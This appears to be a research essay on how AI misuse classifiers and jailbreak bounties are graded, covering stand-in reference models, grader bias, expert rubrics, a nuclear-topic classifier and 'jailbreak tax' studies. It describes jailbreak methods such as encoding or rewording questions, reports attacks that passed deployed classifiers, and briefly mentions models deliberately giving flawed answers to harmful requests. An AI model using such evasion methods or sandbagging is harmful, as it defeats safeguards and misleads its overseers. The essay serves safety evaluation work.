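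Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Much of this was because accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve higher marks. After controlling for accuracy, they still found correlations of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version, with 41% to the Llama model's 51%.

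They also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, a grader from another company will become less useful as an independent check. But the study used multiple-choice questions to measure similarity and didn't establish that similarity causes the higher marks.

Goel and colleagues also trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model gained more when the two had made different mistakes before training. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, though it fell to −0.35 after they controlled for the difference in accuracy. This might help explain why Cunningham and colleagues' probe did no better with labels from a larger classifier. The probe and the larger classifier both relied on Claude Sonnet 4,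 so the classifier may have had little to add.

### Does a grader favour its own family?

Judges can also favour a familiar style of writing. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three large models compare the students' answers to new questions.

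Their preference leakage score measures how much more often a judge prefers its own student than the other judge does. Let $W(i,j)$ be the share of comparisons that student $i$ wins when model $j$ is the judge, and let $A(i,j)$ be the average of $W(i,i)$ and $W(i,j)$. The score for two models is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W(i,i)-A(i,j)}{A(i,j)} + \frac{W(j,j)-A(j,i)}{A(j,i)}\right)$$

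Suppose GPT-4o gives its student 60% of the wins and Gemini gives the same student 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is a fifth above it. If Gemini favours its own student by the same proportion, the score is 20%.

Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation between data generator and judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
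| Generator trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models in the same series | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

The bias nearly disappeared when the judge came from an older series by the same company. Readers cannot place Anthropic's systems in this table without the names of its graders and stand-ins.

The effect is also less general than it appears from the table. All four rows come from one pair of companies, OpenAI and Google, and one small student model. In the main experiment, the scores were large whenever Gemini was a judge and close to zero when the judges were GPT-4o and Llama. This could mean that Gemini's preferences were unusual or that GPT-4o and Llama had similar preferences.

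Style explains part of the bias. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the bias score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias didn't depend on the judges recognising their own students' answers, which they could do only about as well as by guessing. A small trained classifier, however, could tell which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time.

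A misuse classifier produces only a score, so it has no writing style for a grader to favour, but the grader also has to read the guarded model's answers. If a Claude grader is too generous to answers that sound like Claude, it will count some failed jailbreaks as successes. That would make the safeguards look worse than they are and cost Anthropic some bounty money. A gap in knowledge makes the safeguards look better than they are, which could give Anthropic false confidence.

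Favouritism is probably also weaker when the judge uses a rubric. Li and colleagues found the least bias on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and less bias when judges commented on completeness than when they commented on fairness. A grader has less room for taste when checking whether an answer mentions an oven temperature than when choosing the better of two essays.

None of these three studies tests misuse classifiers. A search found no study that trains such classifiers on data from different model families and checks whether a test from the same family as the training data overrates them. Among the closest, partly relevant work, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten safety classifiers and found a large generalisation gap. It suggests that high scores on public benchmarks may reflect overfitting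 or leaked test questions. This is evidence that a familiar test can overstate a misuse classifier's performance, but the familiarity came from public benchmarks rather than from using the same stand-in for the training data and the test.

*MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety testing, addresses the grading problem more directly. Its judge was GPT-5.2 and its attacker was also a model from the GPT family, so the researchers checked the judge's verdicts with WildGuard, an open classifier built on a model from the French company Mistral. The two agreed on 98.3% of 1,175 direct requests. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.65, where 1 is perfect.

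On 290 attacks spread over several messages, agreement fell to 62.1%, or 0.28 after the correction. With the judge's "soft" scoring, which presumably also counts partial compliance, the figures were 77.9% and 0.53. Graders from different families agreed well on easy cases but much less well on the kind of attack they would have to grade in a bounty. WildGuard matched human labels on only 72.9% of 140 such attacks, so many of the disagreements could have been its mistakes, and they don't show that GPT-5.2 favoured models from its own family.

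### The stand-in chooses the attacks

The automated test's filter, which kept only attacks that worked on a helpful-only model, could remove some of the most dangerous ones. Suppose someone asks for a sourdough recipe in a very difficult code. The helpful-only model can't read the code and answers with nonsense, so the developer discards the attack. A more capable guarded model might decode the request and write out the recipe, in which case the developer has excluded an attack that works on the model that needs protection.

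This risk was probably small in the published test, because the helpful-only model and the guarded model were both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It would grow if a developer used an old set of attacks to test the safeguards on newer models. The developer would then need to retry attacks that the filter had rejected.

The evaluation would be more circular if similar filters chose both the training attacks and the test attacks, because the classifier would then face an easy test. Neither published result has this problem. A similar filter did choose training attacks for the first bounty's system, but people wrote the attacks in the bounty. The classifiers in the automated test didn't train on invented attacks.

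### Measuring against the developer's own model

In both papers, an attack succeeds if it extracts enough of what an unguarded model would output. This is the right comparison for measuring what the safeguards remove. If the unguarded model can't produce a sourdough recipe, a jailbreak can't extract one, and that failure shouldn't count for or against the classifier. A stricter standard written by master bakers would wrongly credit the classifier for it.

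The comparison can't measure how dangerous the leaked information is. A jailbreak that extracts the stand-in's own mistakes can get full marks without endangering anyone. With a very capable model, half of a reference answer might be enough to cause serious harm. To judge the danger, a developer needs a separate measure of what the unguarded model can do, such as the tests of helpful-only models that specialists carry out for Anthropic's system cards.

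The relative standard also makes it hard to compare systems over time, because a more knowledgeable stand-in raises the pass mark. A falling success rate could therefore result from better safeguards, a more knowledgeable stand-in, or both.

Cunningham and colleagues' four red-teaming campaigns may have this problem. The guarded models changed between campaigns, and the paper doesn't specify which unguarded models set the standard in each. If Anthropic updated the references along with the guarded models, later attackers had to extract more to succeed. If it kept the old references for the questions it reused, the standard for those questions stayed the same but no longer described what the newest model could provide.

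### Different classifiers, same training data

Two classifiers from the same family can still make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe with two separate classifiers, all trained on the same kind of data. The probe's ranking of the recorded attacks agreed less with the ranking from the classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 than the two classifiers' rankings agreed with each other.

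Cunningham and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the probe's errors are more independent. But the rankings include every attempt, and only attempts near the blocking threshold affect what gets through. Their better evidence comes from averaging the classifiers' scores. Adding the probe to the Haiku classifier reduced successful attacks substantially, while adding the smaller separate classifier helped only modestly. They chose each pair's weights using the same attacks as the comparison, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

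Classifiers from the same model family, trained on the same data, don't necessarily fail on the same inputs. The probe uses another model's internal activations, while the separate classifiers process the text directly. Either the method or the underlying model could explain why their failures differ.

This independence is most useful for familiar content. In the invented example, suppose the developer adds a second classifier with the same miss rates and completely independent errors, and an answer gets through only if both miss it. The miss rate on familiar content falls from 5% to 0.25%. On unfamiliar content it falls from 90% to 81%. The true miss rate is then

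$$0.10 \times 0.81 + 0.90 \times 0.0025 \approx 0.083$$

or 8.3%, while the test reports 0.25%. The developer has made a real improvement, but the test makes it look like a twentyfold one. Even this is optimistic, because two classifiers with the same gap in their training data would probably miss many of the same unfamiliar answers.

### Do human attackers break the circle?

Human red-teamers remove part of the circularity. A red-teamer can invent a disguise that no Claude model would generate, and can keep changing it until it works. Some participants in the first bounty also used other language models to help develop attacks. If the classifiers had only learned to recognise the jailbreaks a stand-in model produces, participants would presumably have exposed this weakness quickly.

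The human red-teamers were still answering Anthropic's questions, and their results were still graded against rubrics drawn from an unguarded model. If a red-teamer extracts a method that the unguarded model can't produce, the grader gives little credit for it, and the leak may never appear in the success rate. Human red-teamers therefore test whether the classifier recognises new ways of disguising requests much better than they test its coverage of dangerous content.

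Red-teamers can also reveal faults in the rubric, but mainly those that award undeserved points. A red-teamer who wants the prize has an incentive to look for such points, and Sharma and colleagues discovered the problem with reworded questions by reading the highest-scoring reports. A dangerous answer that wrongly fails doesn't produce a high-scoring report, so the red-teamer would have to know enough about the subject to realise that the grader was wrong, and then complain.

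Outside organisations have also attacked the systems. Sharma and colleagues thank Britain's AISI, a government institute that tests AI models, and two companies, Haize Labs and Grey Swan, for attacking prototypes. Cunningham and colleagues thank AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI. Neither paper reports separately what these groups found or how they decided whether an attack had succeeded. An organisation that used its own questions and specialists would provide a more independent test than one that borrowed Anthropic's rubrics.

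Experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that had no probe. They probably succeeded through skill and effort, not because of circular grading, but their success shows that a bounty's result can depend on who takes part, even when the attackers are human.

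## What could check or replace the stand-in?

A developer can't find a stand-in's mistakes by asking the same model again, but specialists could write or correct the rubrics, and a government could check a classifier against knowledge that companies don't have. Developers can also use harmless problems with exact answers to measure how much a jailbreak damages a model, which requires no reference answer from a stand-in. Researchers have tried all three approaches, and each corrects a different fault. None of the published examples shows how to produce the thousands of forbidden answers that a classifier learns from, so a developer would still need a stand-in for that.

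### Rubrics written by experts

AISI, the British institute that attacked prototypes of Anthropic's classifiers, has specialists write the rubrics for its own tests. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink describe the method in *Long-Form Tasks*. A model writes step-by-step instructions for a laboratory task, and a language model grades them from 0 to 10. The rubric lists requirements for each score, and an answer earns a score only if it also meets the requirements for every lower one. An answer that scores below 5 lacks something essential and would fail if someone followed it.

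This would keep the yeast recipe, which covered 8 of the 12 topics in the sourdough rubric, from getting a high score. If the specialists required a starter for a score of 2, a recipe without one could get no more than 1, however thoroughly it covered ovens and steam. But an otherwise excellent sourdough recipe that leaves out the starter would also get a 1. AISI therefore calculates a second score, in which each requirement is worth one to four points depending on its importance and difficulty.

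AISI also checks the grader. For each task, two human experts grade five answers that the grader rated feasible. In a published example about genetically modifying petunias, the experts downgraded more than 70% of the answers they checked.

The experts kept closely to the rubric instead of using their own discretion, so the 70% figure mostly reflects a stricter application of the same rules. It doesn't mean that 70% of the instructions would have failed. A common dispute was whether an answer had to name a particular laboratory material or could describe it in general terms, and Pencharz and colleagues leave open whether the name mattered. The check covered only answers that the grader had passed, so it couldn't reveal good answers that the grader had rejected.

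Expert rubrics can still leave out good methods. Pencharz and colleagues warn that the grader gives a low score to any valid approach missing from the rubric, and that experts need a long time to list every approach. A baker who knows about rye sourdough can add it to the rubric, but a stand-in that always describes a white loaf won't. However, AISI based its threshold for feasible instructions on the views of a small group of experts, who can also miss things.

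For shorter questions, with answers of 100 to 400 words, AISI's experts write guidance on what makes an answer correct, partly correct or incorrect. They usually revise it over two or three rounds of trial answers. When AISI tests a new model, experts typically grade 50 of its answers for each set of questions and compare their grades with the automated ones. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, report the agreement as Krippendorff's alpha:

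$$\alpha_K = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. AISI typically gets 0.75 to 0.90 on its finished question sets, so the grader and the experts disagree 10% to 25% as much as they would by chance.

These figures compare a machine with an expert, not one expert with another. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen acknowledge that experts make mistakes and suggest having several grade the same answers, but they don't report how often their experts agreed. A search found no such figure from other evaluators of dangerous answers either. Without one, a value of 0.80 is hard to judge. The grader is about as reliable as a second expert if two experts also reach only 0.80 with each other, but much worse if they reach 0.95.

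Experts can also write wrong answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed this well-known test for language models and found about 29% of the answers in those subjects incorrect or misleading according to the published literature. The experts had spent only a few minutes on each question, and the test's makers hadn't required a full accuracy check. A developer with only ten bounty questions could take much more care over each one.

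Other outside evaluators use similar methods. The research organisation RAND built an automated grader for laboratory instructions, but Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) say in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* that its accuracy needs more rigorous study. They also plan to work on how their rubrics handle the order of steps, which is a weakness of Sharma and colleagues' rubrics too. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, also grades open-ended answers with rubrics, but its recent evaluation of OpenAI models did not systematically test resistance to jailbreaks. These evaluators mostly measure what a model knows, so somebody would still have to apply their rubrics to answers that red-teamers extract.

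Expert knowledge may also become too narrow a standard. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models now exceed the institute's expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions by up to 60%. That baseline measures how well experts answer questions, and an expert with more time could write a better rubric than the baseline suggests. But a rubric written entirely by people might still omit useful material that a strong model would include.

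It would therefore make sense to have experts correct the stand-in's rubrics instead of writing new ones from scratch. Ten questions with 12 topics each would take 120 hours to check at an hour per topic, compared with the roughly 4,700 hours that red-teamers spent on Anthropic's first bounty. The experts could remove the wrong oven temperature, add the rye method and make the starter compulsory. They would need to add missing methods as well as check the listed topics, because checking what is on a list doesn't reveal what was left out.

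### A classifier checked by a nuclear agency

The people who know which details about nuclear weapons are dangerous often can't share that knowledge with a company. Anthropic has worked around this with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the agency began red-teaming Claude in April 2024, and Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment.

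In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier it had developed with the agency, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the agency wrote a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic, which turned it into a classifier.

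To test the classifier, Anthropic needed realistic conversations, but it couldn't hand over its users' chats because it had to protect their privacy. It took example prompts from the agency and generated hundreds of synthetic ones, some worrying and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the agency the results. The agency checked whether the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic used the agency's feedback to improve the classifier, then repeated the process.

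A master baker who has sworn never to reveal how sourdough is made could still give the developer a list of suspicious signs, such as repeated questions about feeding a jar of flour and water. She could also point out which of the developer's sample conversations are mislabeled, without explaining why.

In the preliminary test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These three figures reveal roughly how many prompts of each kind there were. If every error was a missed weapons prompt, and a share $s$ of the prompts were about weapons, then

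$$0.052\,s = 0.038, \qquad s \approx 0.73$$

so only about 27% of the prompts were harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the total as more than 300. With 300 prompts, about 80 would have been harmless.

Finding zero false positives in 80 prompts is weaker evidence than it sounds. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of such prompts would still make no mistakes on 80 of them about 45% of the time. The 95% upper confidence limit on the true false positive rate is about 3.7%. The reported detection rate may also somewhat overstate the classifier's performance, because Anthropic improved the classifier in response to the agency's feedback and doesn't mention keeping a separate set of prompts for a final test.

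After Anthropic deployed it on a portion of Claude's traffic, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East that had brought nuclear weapons into the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier performed well on real traffic, but gives no detection or false-positive rate for that traffic.

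The agency's involvement made the labels more trustworthy, because people with access to secret knowledge checked where the developer had drawn the line. It did less to fill gaps in the data. Anthropic generated the test prompts with a model it did not name, and the agency presumably left the most sensitive signs off a list it had to share. Both the classifier and its test could therefore miss a dangerous line of questioning that was too secret to list.

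Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in the institute's *Anthropic has a plan* that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. This is a good argument against treating the classifier as a barrier that keeps secrets in, but it is less convincing against monitoring, since a flagged conversation can show what a user is trying to do even if Claude has no secrets to reveal. Public information can also matter. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* describes an undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public sources.

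The published work covers conversations that might be dangerous but not the grading of answers. The agency could presumably also grade a jailbreak's answers on its own secure computers and return only a pass or a fail. A pass on a single answer might reveal a secret by confirming that the answer was right. Reporting one total for a whole set of questions would reveal less.

### Harmless problems with exact answers

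Another approach avoids dangerous subjects. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) made models refuse harmless problems whose answers anyone can check, then used jailbreaks to get the models to answer them.

For example, a developer could teach a model to refuse arithmetic about bread. One problem might ask how much water a baker needs for 500 grams of flour if the water weighs 70% as much as the flour. The answer is 350 grams, so nobody needs a stand-in, a rubric or a specialist to grade it. The developer measures the model's accuracy before teaching it to refuse, then measures it again on the answers that a jailbreak extracts. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the model has lost:

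$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy under the jailbreak}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

If the model originally solved 90% of the problems and solves 45% under the jailbreak, the tax is 50%. Refusals don't count towards either figure, so a jailbreak that rarely works can still have a low tax.

Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse in three ways. They told some models not to discuss a subject and trained others to refuse it. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to seem to be about crime or weapons, so that Anthropic's own safety training would make the model refuse. Strange wording alone might confuse a model, so they also wrote versions about things such as unicorns and magic potions. They kept a crime or weapons problem only if the model could solve the magical version.

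The study tested eight attacks on five sets of problems. The largest loss was 92% of the original accuracy, on mathematics. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26%. Attacks that reworded the problem reduced accuracy the most, while removing the refusals by further training reduced it very little. That is encouraging for anyone who makes a stand-in by retraining a model, although the models in this test had learned to refuse only one harmless subject.

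There was no clear link between how often an attack worked and how much it reduced the model's accuracy. Of two attacks with nearly the same success rate, one could leave a model almost intact while the other left it barely able to do basic arithmetic.

Anthropic researchers Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) later applied the same idea to newer models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They tested 28 jailbreaks, more than half of them from Anthropic's bounty programme, on five sets of biology questions. They tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%.

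This seems to contradict Nikolić and colleagues, who found that a Llama model with 405 billion parameters had about as high a jailbreak tax as much smaller ones. Differences between the attacks may explain this. Most of the 28 attacks encoded the question, and stronger models are better at decoding. The most damaging attacks in the earlier study reworded the question, which may have removed information that no model could recover.

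Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find jailbreaks that did less damage than the two they tried on Claude Opus 4, and evidently attackers have. In newer tests by Zhu and colleagues, the strongest attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%. On three guarded models, it got 92% to 100% of 25 forbidden biology prompts past Anthropic's deployed classifier. The test was small, but it shows that developers can't rely on successful attacks to visibly damage a model's answers. Most of the other jailbreaks rarely got past the classifier.

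It is uncertain whether these numbers carry over to dangerous subjects. Zhu and colleagues used harmless biology questions and say they assume the loss transfers. Both studies come closest to the real subject with questions from a biosecurity test, but those are multiple choice. The research organisation Epoch AI notes in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that models quickly reach top scores on automatically graded tests of this kind, with uncertain implications for biological risk.

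A small tax on single questions could become a large one over a long answer. For a model that gets each of the 12 details in a sourdough recipe right 95% of the time, a tax of 7.7% would reduce its accuracy on each detail to about 88%, and its chance of a perfect recipe from 54% to

$$(0.95 \times 0.923)^{12} \approx 21\%$$

if the errors were independent. Zhu and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment in which a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 worked through an extended task under a selection of the jailbreaks. It lost 40% on average, far more than on the questions.

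The guarded model could also answer dangerous questions differently from harmless ones. Some models can give deliberately flawed answers to harmful requests, and a test that uses only harmless biology questions would miss this.

Problems with exact answers avoid the risks of a wrong reference answer and a lenient grader. They can't show whether a classifier recognises dangerous content, because they don't contain any, but a bounty could use them to supplement its rubric. When a red-teamer's jailbreak passes the rubric, the developer could also test it on a few hundred of these harmless problems. If the jailbreak halved the model's accuracy, the developer would have a good reason to doubt the details in the answers that passed.

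### Models from other companies

A developer could also have another company's model write a second set of reference answers. The two sets would be only somewhat independent, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. But where the answers differ, at least one may be wrong, so the developer could direct the experts' limited time to those topics. For example, if one answer gives 150 °C as the baking temperature for sourdough and the other gives 240 °C, the developer could ask a baker.

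How the developer combines the answers matters as much as where they come from. If only one of five references comes from another company's model and describes rye sourdough, the majority filter will drop the rye, and the developer will gain nothing from the other model. To fill gaps, the developer could instead write a separate rubric from each model's answers and accept a jailbreak that passes any of them. This would catch more real leaks but also give red-teamers more ways to score points with harmless text.

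The other model would probably be weaker. Companies are unlikely to lend each other their helpful-only models, so the realistic choice is an open model with its refusals removed. The AI Security Institute puts open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The institute doesn't measure how much worse their reference answers would be, and a search found no study that does.

A weaker stand-in would also lower the pass mark, so more jailbreaks would pass. Its knowledge would be weakest on recent or specialised material, where the developer most needs a second opinion. A weaker model may matter less for classifier training, because Deshpande and colleagues found that a smaller generator often produced better examples than a larger one. Knowledge injection could fill some of the gaps in the model's knowledge.

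Mixed panels of graders are easier to arrange because a grader only has to read the answers. AISI's method for long tasks reports the median score from a panel of language models, which can come from different companies. Pencharz and colleagues don't measure how independent the graders are.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose each of three graders wrongly passes 10% of harmless answers, and the panel goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, the panel wrongly passes

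$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%$$

of harmless answers. If half of each grader's errors are ones that all three make together, the figure is about 5.8%. The panel is still better than a single grader, but most of its remaining errors are ones that a fourth similar grader would probably make too.

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that running the same grader several times and taking the most common grade improved results less than rewriting the grader's instructions did, with steeply diminishing returns after ten repeats. They also found no sign that AISI's graders favoured their own answers. That is somewhat reassuring about graders that follow detailed guidance, but a mixed panel would not correct a mistake in the guidance itself, such as a wrong oven temperature, because all of its members would apply it.

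### Storing the answers and sharing the models

Better reference answers are also more dangerous to keep. If someone stole a sourdough rubric with the wrong oven temperature, it would partly mislead them, but a rubric that a master baker had corrected would be a reliable guide. The training data are a larger hazard because they contain many complete answers.

Nuclear subjects may also pose a legal problem. Princeton CITP recounts that the US government classified the student's 1976 design and made it illegal to distribute, even though he had used only public information. A model's answer on the same subject could presumably be classified too, so a developer might not be allowed to send it to an outside expert for checking.

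Once a developer has a rubric and a pass mark, it can delete the five full reference answers, because it no longer needs them to grade a jailbreak. Deleting them would make a disputed grade harder to investigate, though, and the rubric would still contain the most important details. Testing jailbreaks on harmless problems with exact answers avoids the hazard completely.

The first bounty left out questions too sensitive to show to outsiders. A small group of specialists with security clearances could test those separately. Government testers in the United States and Britain have already examined Anthropic's classifiers before and after deployment, according to the company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

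Most outsiders can't check a stand-in's answers because they can't use the stand-in. Nikolić and colleagues asked developers to give researchers access to models that haven't had safety training, so that they could measure the jailbreak tax on genuinely harmful tasks.

The EU's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) encourages wider access to models in an appendix on testing for serious risks. Companies that sign it agree to give their evaluation teams adequate access to a model, including, as appropriate, the versions with the fewest safety measures, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". The evaluators should also receive relevant training data and test sets where appropriate, which could include a stand-in's reference answers.

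The same terms apply to independent outside evaluators. They must have expertise in the risk, suitable security and, if they need confidential information, an agreement to protect it. The company can't store or analyse their prompts or the model's answers without their permission. A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. For example, a public call open for 20 business days is a sufficient search.

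The code has limited force. Companies can comply with the EU's AI Act in another way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin only on 2 August 2026. The safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. The wording "if it exists" also means a company without a helpful-only version doesn't have to make one.

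The EU's AI Office can request a detailed description of a company's evaluations and safeguards, which might reveal who or what wrote the reference answers. The public gets only a summary, and the company may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards if published.
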